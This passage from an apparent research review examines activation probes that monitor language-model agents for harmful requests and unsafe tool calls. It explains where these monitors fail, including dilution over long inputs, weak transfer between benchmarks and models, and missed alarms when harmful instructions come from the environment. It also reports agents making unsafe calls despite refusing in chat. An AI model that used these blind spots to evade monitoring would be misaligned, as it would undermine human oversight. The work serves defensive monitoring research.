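Using every token creates a problem when inputs get longer. Kramár and colleagues ran into it while building probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their label also concerns content, since they monitor only user input. They trained most of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on prompts containing whole code repositories. The harmless examples among these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

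Suppose a probe scores each token of a harmful request +5 and each ordinary token −1. A 100-token request averages +5 on its own. When the request is inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average over the whole input is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, can have the same problem because its weights must add up to 1.

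Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution but produces false alarms. If each ordinary token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a text of 900,000 such tokens would set off the probe 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages.

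| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single-token scores (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected design | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

In the last row, training on long examples also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected design performs almost as well without them. A probe can therefore fail badly to transfer because of how it combines tokens, even when the hidden states still contain the signal.

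The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 9% of short ones. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. Agents' contexts are long and multi-turn because every tool result adds text. A probe that reads only the last few tokens avoids the dilution from long contexts, but it could miss evidence from earlier in the run.

### Tests on agent benchmarks

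Jiao and Anderson tested transfer between six benchmarks of agent runs, each with its own definition of unsafe behavior. They trained linear probes to classify a complete run as safe or unsafe, first on training data from all six benchmarks and then without data from the one they tested on. The table shows macro-F1 in percent.

| Test benchmark | Qwen3 4B, all six in training | Qwen3 4B, benchmark left out | Llama 3.1 8B, all six in training | Llama 3.1 8B, benchmark left out |
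|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 89.1 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 79.7 | 51.0 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 89.5 | 45.1 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 67.5 | 47.5 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 66.6 | 45.5 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 | 81.6 | 58.3 |

Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 50 on balanced data. The probes keep roughly 41% of their margin over that baseline on Qwen and 26% on Llama. Some of the loss may come from misplaced thresholds. The problem is not limited to probes, since AgentDoG, a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers fine-tuned to judge agent runs, averaged 61.1 on the same runs. The best of Jiao and Anderson's more complex probes reached 65.7.

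They also found a reason why probes for harmful content might miss unsafe tool use. In one set of paired runs, both runs had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. A direction built from such pairs ranked up to 98% of them correctly in ordinary language models. Its accuracy was near chance when the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called. This direction was nearly perpendicular to one for harmful content, and each ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. The tool-use pairs come from two categories of one benchmark, so they represent a narrow form of unsafe tool use.

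All these probes evaluate a run after it has ended. The OpenAgentSafety runs come from other agents, including GPT-4o, so the backbone only processes a transcript. Its hidden states can't contain the other agent's plans, so the probe must rely on what the transcript records.

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead read the hidden state before each command. Their agents worked on 194 command-line tasks, about half of them malicious. On tasks kept out of training, the probes appeared to predict actions well, identifying harmful steps with 99.2% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, 97.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and 95.3% for Gemma 2 9B.

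However, a probe could have achieved much of that accuracy just by recognising malicious tasks. Every step of a harmless task counts as benign, while the only steps included from malicious tasks are those that carry out the attack and those where the model refuses. The test leaves out the ordinary steps in between, which a probe that detects only the task's purpose would misclassify.

The refusals are some evidence that the probes detect more than whether a task is malicious. Gemma's test runs contained at least 27 strong refusals, and the published percentages fit a test of 86 steps. A probe that recognised only malicious tasks would have misclassified all the refusals, which is hard to reconcile with 95.3% accuracy. But if the model had already refused earlier in the run, the probe could have detected that from the context.

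In a second test, probes applied one step before each harmful command reached 92.3% accuracy on Llama (apparently 12 of 13 cases) and 96.8% on Qwen (apparently 30 of 31). Every case was positive, so a probe that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. A probe that recognises malicious tasks would also be expected to raise early alarms. When the harmful instruction came from the agent's environment and the user's request was innocent, the Qwen probe did not reliably raise an alarm.

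### From a chat refusal to a tool call

Two further studies tested whether a safety signal from one setting still works when the model chooses an action. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless chat prompts, then applied it to requests with tools available. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke any of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected data or leaving out a required approval.

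A lower reading along the direction predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.76–0.86. The direction transfers from chat to tool use, but it may not indicate how dangerous a call is. When the models called a tool in response to a harmful request, 73–100% of the calls were unsafe, so predicting an unsafe call was nearly the same as predicting any call. Restoring the reading to its chat level reversed 13–90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction affects whether the model acts more than how safely it acts.

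Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, trained probes on a model's activations as it judged whether a policy allowed a proposed action, then applied them unchanged as the model chose its next tool call. On unfamiliar kinds of scenario, the AUROCs at the best of several layers were 0.875 for Qwen3 32B, 0.840 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.756 for Mistral Small. Picking the best layer probably makes these figures a little optimistic. The threshold shifted between the two settings, which lowered balanced accuracy, but a simple recalibration recovered much of the loss.

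These probes detect whether an action is forbidden, not whether the model will take it. Steering a model's activations towards "forbidden" had only 1.0–3.6% as much effect on its choice as steering with a direction built for the choice itself. As with tool need, a model's activations can encode the relevant information while the model acts against it.

### Do the results conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the labels.

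| Study | What the label records | Content or action? | When the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Whether the conversation suggests serious consequences | Content | Over the whole conversation |
| Kramár and colleagues | Whether the user seeks help with a cyberattack | Content | Over the whole input |
| Jiao and Anderson | Whether any step of the run was unsafe | Both | After the run |
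| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Whether a proposed action breaks the policy | An action the model may not take | Before the choice |
| Luo and colleagues | Whether the next command carries out an attack | Next action | Before the command |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whether the call breaks a rule | Next action | Before the call |
| Fomin and colleagues, Llama test | Whether the model continues unsafe behavior | Future behavior | After the supplied unsafe text |

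A content probe can succeed whenever the evidence is in the text. A probe for the next action also has to predict how the model will respond, and similar content can lead to different responses. Gupta and colleagues found that when models refused a harmful request in chat, they still made an unsafe call in 10–52% of the matching cases with tools. The success of the high-stakes probes therefore doesn't contradict the failures Fomin and colleagues report.

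The type of label can't fully explain why some probes transfer better than others, though. Jiao and Anderson's probes classify recorded text, much as the high-stakes probes do, and still lost most of their margin on new benchmarks. An obvious difference is that one model labelled all the high-stakes data, while each agent benchmark used its own policy. Relabelling the six benchmarks by a single standard would show how much of the loss comes from differences in definitions.

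Probes can predict some agent outcomes in advance. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B predicted three steps ahead whether the agent would fail at a household task in a text-based simulation, with an AUROC of 0.989. An agent that has lost track of its goal may already be in a state that makes failure likely, so detecting that state can be enough to predict the failure. A harmful call may be harder to predict because it may depend on a single choice that the context leaves open.

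An operator can use a content probe, which responds to the subject of a conversation, to select conversations for a closer check. It is much less suited to blocking individual calls, because a conversation about money or medical records can include many harmless lookups, and the probe may flag them all.

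## Can a probe be carried from one model family to another?

Researchers who changed the backbone have nearly always trained a new probe for it. The alternative is to keep the old probe and translate the new model's hidden states so the probe can use them. Researchers have done this between model families for sentiment, answer correctness and several other properties, often with little loss. It works well only if the texts used to fit the translation resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Nobody appears to have transferred a tool-use probe between families this way, and for some tool-use labels the probe would give the wrong answer even if the translation were perfect.

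### How to translate a probe

A probe's weights don't work on another model as they stand, because each model arranges its hidden states differently. But both models can read the same texts. Call the model that the probe came from the source and the new model the target. Researchers run both on the same texts and look for a table of numbers A and a list of offsets c such that

h_source ≈ A·h_target + c

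Substituting this into the probe's total gives

w·h_source + b ≈ w·(A·h_target + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_target + (b + w·c)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The carried probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe on the target, with weights Aᵀw and bias b + w·c. Once the operator has computed these, the map and the source model are no longer necessary.

Suppose the source stores tool need in its first number and the topic in its second, and its probe has w = (2, 0) and b = −1. The target stores the topic first. Its second number is twice the need plus 1. A request with need 1.5 and topic 0.3 then has the hidden state (1.5, 0.3) in the source and (0.3, 4) in the target. To get back to the source, halve the target's second number, subtract 0.5, and put the result first:

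A = [0, 0.5; 1, 0] and c = (−0.5, 0)

The carried probe has weights Aᵀw = (0, 1) and bias −1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −2. For this request, the source probe's total is 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, and the carried probe's total is 4 − 2 = 2. The two probes also give equal totals on every other request, although their weights, (2, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0. Applying the source probe directly to the target's activations would have used the topic and given −0.4.

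Real maps are much larger. A map from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B has 2,880 × 4,096 entries, or about 11.8 million. With only a few thousand texts, many different maps fit perfectly, so researchers usually use ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared entries of A.

Ridge regression also makes it easier to see what a carried probe is. Let X hold the target's hidden states and Y the source's, with one row per text and the averages subtracted. Then

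Aᵀw = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(Yw)

where I is the identity matrix. Yw is just the list of the source probe's totals, up to a constant. The same formula describes a ridge regression that predicts those totals directly from the target's hidden states. Carrying a probe in this way is therefore the same as training a new one with the old probe's outputs in place of labels. The carried probe inherits the old probe's mistakes, and the texts must include cases on which the old probe gives different outputs.

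### The same model with different numerics

The smallest change is to run the same model with a different number format or batch size (the number of requests processed together). Both affect rounding, so the hidden states change slightly. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. He then tested them without any map across three number formats and three batch sizes, which gave 5,568 measurements.

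Accuracy at the last prompt token never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. For some of the probes, Khatri also compared the outputs of two runs example by example.

| Where the probe reads | Outputs that changed | When both runs had the same tokens | When the tokens differed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
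| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Most of the changes after the prompt occur because the two runs' text differs. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the runs then continue from different text. Most of this doesn't show up in accuracy because about as many outputs change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

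A probe at the last prompt token should therefore still work after such a change, but the model's decision may differ. When Khatri changed only the batch size in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 0.14% of probe outputs at the prompt changed, compared with 2.1% of the model's first tokens. In Qwen3's direct-answer mode, the first token determines whether the reply is a tool call, so a different batch size could reverse some decisions without changing an action probe's prediction. Khatri's prompts contained no tools, so the rate for tool calls could be higher or lower.

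Float16 failed on Gemma 3 4B because the model's hidden states exceeded the largest number the format can hold, leaving no valid numbers in three of the four layers tested. The study covers only two fairly easy tasks and batches of up to 16 requests. A probe with a threshold set for very few false alarms may tolerate less rounding error.

### Before and after training for tool use

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 3B with a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to call tools. RL rewards a model for good outputs. The trained version started as a copy of the original and has the same architecture, so one might expect a probe to work on both without a map.

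The researchers trained 48 crosscoders and didn't test a probe. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it represents two models' hidden states for the same text as one list of features. In 36 of the crosscoders, some features could affect only the RL model and others only the base model.

The most influential feature reserved for the RL model responded to the markers around tool calls and replies. Strengthening it raised the share of prompts on which the RL model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82, 40 prompts). When the researchers replaced the base model's hidden states with the crosscoders' reconstructions, the model named a correct tool on 6.8% of prompts on average, up from 0%, but did not produce the required call format in any of the 48 runs.

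Shportko and colleagues infer that the two models partly share the information about which tool to use, but that the mechanism for producing the exact format is specific to the RL model. If so, a need probe might still work after this kind of training, but an action probe that relies on format features would have little signal to detect in the base model.

The evidence for that division is limited. The training method forced the reserved features to belong to one model. In a comparable crosscoder without reserved features, the features that leaned most towards the RL model were mixed in with the rest. There is also no comparison with an autoencoder trained on the base model alone, so the 6.8% could come from the reconstruction itself rather than from the RL model.

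### From one family to another

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of transfer between model families in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a map for each of the 110 ordered pairs of models. They used the maps to transfer three tools: a direction that steers a model to refuse requests, a direction that scores how correct an answer is, and a sentiment probe for film reviews.

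For each pair of models, they used unlabelled texts to fit a ridge map from the source's hidden states to the target's. They then passed the source's hidden states for the labelled examples through the map and rebuilt the tool from the results. The table gives the rebuilt tool's effect as a share of the effect of the target's own tool. For correctness, the effect is the improvement over choosing the model's most probable answer. The last column gives plain accuracy, which was 89.5% for the targets' own sentiment probes.

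| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness on ARC (science questions) | Correctness on TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled texts from the tool's own task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar texts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematical word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
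| *Control: random direction, ordinary questions* | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The random directions had almost no effect on refusal and performed at or below the baseline on the other tasks, so the carried tools transferred something specific. When the map included task texts, refusal steering worked as well between families as within them. The correctness and sentiment tools also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models. They recovered 93–101% on TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61–92% on ARC.

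The low ARC score with ordinary questions is especially relevant to tool use because it shows that matching the subject was not enough when the format differed. The map was fitted on 5,400 questions alone, including 600 from ARC, but the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these results to how much of a tool's direction the texts used to fit the map cover. For each independent direction of variation in the source model's hidden states, a ridge map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the tool's component along that direction, where s is the texts' total squared variation along it and λ is the ridge penalty.

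For example, suppose a tool's direction has equal components, (1, 1), along two such directions. If s is 99λ along the first and λ/9 along the second, the map keeps 99% of the first component and 10% of the second, leaving (0.99, 0.10). The coverage score is the length of this remainder divided by the original length, or 0.995/1.414 = 0.70. If the texts don't vary at all along the tool's direction, the score is 0 and the map carries none of that direction over.

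If the two models are linearly related on the relevant texts, the carried tool's expected error provably comes only from the part that the map loses. This agreed well with experiments, in which refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. An operator can calculate the score without labels from the target model, but can't use it to identify the best source model. For a fixed set of texts, the score had almost no correlation with which model pairs transferred refusal well.

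Coverage also explains why some earlier maps failed. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found that maps fitted on one domain fail on another. In the new experiments, a map fitted on one of nine domains had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average. Even a map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth, while one fitted on all nine scored 0.47.

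A map doesn't have to reproduce the whole hidden state, though, because only errors along the probe's direction affect the probe's output. At the layers used for correctness, the nine-domain map had an R² of 0.38, yet it transferred 77% of the improvement on TruthfulQA.

Coverage may not explain every failure. Armstrong and colleagues also cite work by Syed, who carried a direction for misaligned behavior across four families. The direction changed the models' behavior, but random directions changed it about as much. Agarwal found that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues did not see this decline with their two smallest target models.

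### A shared space for many models

Fitting a map for every pair becomes impractical with many models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects each model to a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and one out of it, and all the models share two small neural networks. Training uses the same passages for every model, cut where all the tokenizers have a boundary. The system learns to reconstruct each model's hidden states, both from that model's representation in the shared space and from the other models' representations. It also learns to place different models' representations of the same passage close together.

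The shared space was built from Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. It was then frozen, and OLMo 2 7B was added by training only OLMo's two adapters on unlabelled text. Probes trained on the four source models' combined entries had an average AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each model's own hidden states. The combined probes scored 0.959 on OLMo without any OLMo labels or new thresholds.

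The average covers nine properties: refusal, mathematics, science, factual questions, sycophancy, toxicity, sentiment, emotion and bias. For four of them, the positive and negative examples come from different datasets. The toxicity test, for example, contrasts toxic online comments with news articles, so a probe can succeed by recognising which dataset a text came from. For the five properties whose positive and negative examples come from the same dataset, the average on OLMo was 0.931. Bias scored lowest, at 0.853, compared with 0.956–0.988 on the source models. No probe was trained on OLMo itself, so it isn't clear how much of that drop came from the transfer.

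Kim and colleagues also selected models that were easy to align. They fitted a ridge map between Llama 3.2 3B and each of nine candidates, then checked how often a passage's mapped state was closest to the correct one of 4,096 states. Four candidates succeeded on 98.6–99.6% of passages. The other five, Gemma 3 4B, Phi-3.5 mini, Mistral 7B, Yi 1.5 6B and Apertus 8B, succeeded on at most 4.7%, and the researchers left them out.

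This seems to conflict with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who transferred tools to and from Gemma, Phi and Mistral models. Both results could be right, because picking out one passage among thousands requires a much more exact map than preserving a single direction. The two studies also used different model versions, texts and ways of scaling the hidden states. Running both tests on the same model pairs would show whether models that fail the screen can still share a probe.

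### Nobody has tested this on a tool-use probe

None of the nine properties in the shared space concerns tool use, and neither do the three tools that Armstrong and colleagues transferred. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses a linear map, fitted on harmless tool-use inputs, to transfer a steering direction for tool actions to a larger model in the same family. The results were uneven, and in one case a control direction had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues tried to use a tool vector from one family in another, but it didn't work.

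The cross-family results also don't cover the two models that Tatsat and Shater used, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Neither cross-family study includes GPT-OSS, and the smaller Gemma 3 model failed the screen for the shared space.

### Why tool use may be harder to carry

Whether a task needs a tool can depend on the model. A probe trained to predict this for one model and carried to another still estimates whether the first model would fail without a tool, even if the operator wants to know about the second. On When2Tool, Qwen3 1.7B failed 77% of tasks without tools and Qwen3 32B failed 42%. If the small model fails every task that the large one fails, a perfect probe for the small model, carried perfectly to the large one, would output "needed" on 77% of tasks and be wrong on 35% of all tasks. It would recommend a tool on 60% of the tasks that the large model can do alone. A better map between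 the two models' activations can't correct this, because it only reproduces the small model's label more faithfully.

The carried probe might still rank tasks well, since tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for another. A new threshold could remove many of the errors. An action probe has a similar problem because it predicts whether the source model would call a tool, and models differ widely in how often they call tools.

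Model families also format tool calls differently. Qwen3 opens a call with a special token, while other models may use a different marker or ordinary text. Gong and colleagues traced how Qwen3 8B turns its decision into that token. In late layers, several attention heads draw on the format instructions, and one feature responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions. When the researchers set this feature on "discuss" prompts to its value on the matching "write" prompts, the model called a tool on 37% of the "discuss" prompts, compared with 6.5% for a control feature. A probe that relies on such features could fail on a model with a different template.

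The templates also complicate the map, because the two models no longer receive the same text. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues handled this by putting each instruction in each model's own chat format and pairing the hidden states at the last token. That worked, but tool templates differ more between models because they also contain the tool descriptions and the rules for writing a call.

The map must also connect the right layers. Yeats and colleagues found that the best layer for a probe of faulty calls varies widely between models. In Qwen3 8B, Gong and colleagues found that the difference between "write" and "discuss" prompts along their tool-call vector was near zero for the first fifteen layers and rose sharply in layers 20 to 23. For Qwen3 4B, they applied the vector at layer 26 of 36, but the shared space of Kim and colleagues uses that model's activations from layer 18. The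 shared space could miss much of the decision to call, unless layer 18 represents the decision in a different direction. A need probe may be less affected, because a probe using only the middle layer of Qwen3 4B did well on When2Tool.

Finally, maps fitted on ordinary text may not work in agent contexts. The shared space was trained on web pages, instructions, code and mathematics, with each document limited to 4,000 characters. Agent conversations like those in τ²-Bench are much longer and include long lists of tools and the results of earlier calls. If adding a candidate answer to a question was enough to make a map fail, these contexts could easily do the same.

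Adding unlabelled agent steps to the fitting texts should help. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough, and similar texts from other datasets recovered most of the effect for all three tools. But the sample has to include both steps that need a tool and steps that don't. In one of the runs by Armstrong and colleagues, the small samples of added reviews were all positive, and the sentiment probe did not improve steadily as the samples grew. If 88% of steps need a tool, as on BFCL, about 13% of random samples of 16 steps would contain only steps that need one.

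### Is a map cheaper than retraining?

Carrying a probe to another model takes no new labels, but the operator must run both models on the same texts and have access to their hidden states. Armstrong and colleagues used 5,400 questions plus a few hundred task texts, though the task texts alone worked about as well. Adding a model to the shared space means training 13 to 25 million adapter weights for 3,000 steps. About 10,000 text positions were enough for OLMo. Retraining the probe instead requires only the new model and some labels. Sun and colleagues got useful need probes from as few as 90 labels.

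A carried probe quickly loses its advantage over a newly trained one as labels become available. When the data used to fit the map between models included 10 unlabelled reviews from the task, the carried sentiment probe was 9 points more accurate than a probe trained on 10 labelled reviews. With 25 unlabelled reviews for the map and 25 labelled reviews for training, the newly trained probe was about a point more accurate. On ARC, the carried direction performed about as well as a probe trained on 25 labelled questions.

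For tool use, retraining may not require new labels. If the labels mark whether a tool call is the correct next step, they are just as valid for the new model. The operator can run the new model on the old labelled steps and train a probe directly, using about the same compute as fitting a map.

| Label | What a perfectly carried probe estimates | What a new probe needs |
|---|---|---|
| Need by reference answer | The correct label for either model | Old labelled steps, run through the new model |
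| Risk tier of a tool | The correct label for either model | Old labelled steps, run through the new model |
| Correctness of a finished call | The correct label for either model | Old labelled calls, ideally with some of the new model's own mistakes |
| Need by the model's own failure | Whether the old model would fail | New attempts without tools, with checked answers |
| Action taken | Whether the old model would call a tool | A record of the new model's calls |

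In the first three rows, carrying a probe saves labelling only if the operator has the probe but not its training data, for example because the data are private. In the last two, the carried probe estimates the wrong thing. Software can also collect the record of calls in the last row, so it needs no human labelling.

A shared space makes more sense for tools that take a lot of compute to rebuild, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kim and colleagues trained one SAE on the shared space. For the same passage, any two models had about 24 of their 32 active features in common, including pairs with OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* similarly moves an SAE from one model to another. A probe trained on the first model's SAE features then beat guessing on most datasets in the second model, without retraining. An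 operator who wants a need probe with inspectable features might therefore avoid training an SAE for every new model. For prediction alone, the SAE may be unnecessary, since Tatsat and Shater's probes on raw hidden states were more accurate on Nemotron for both backbones.
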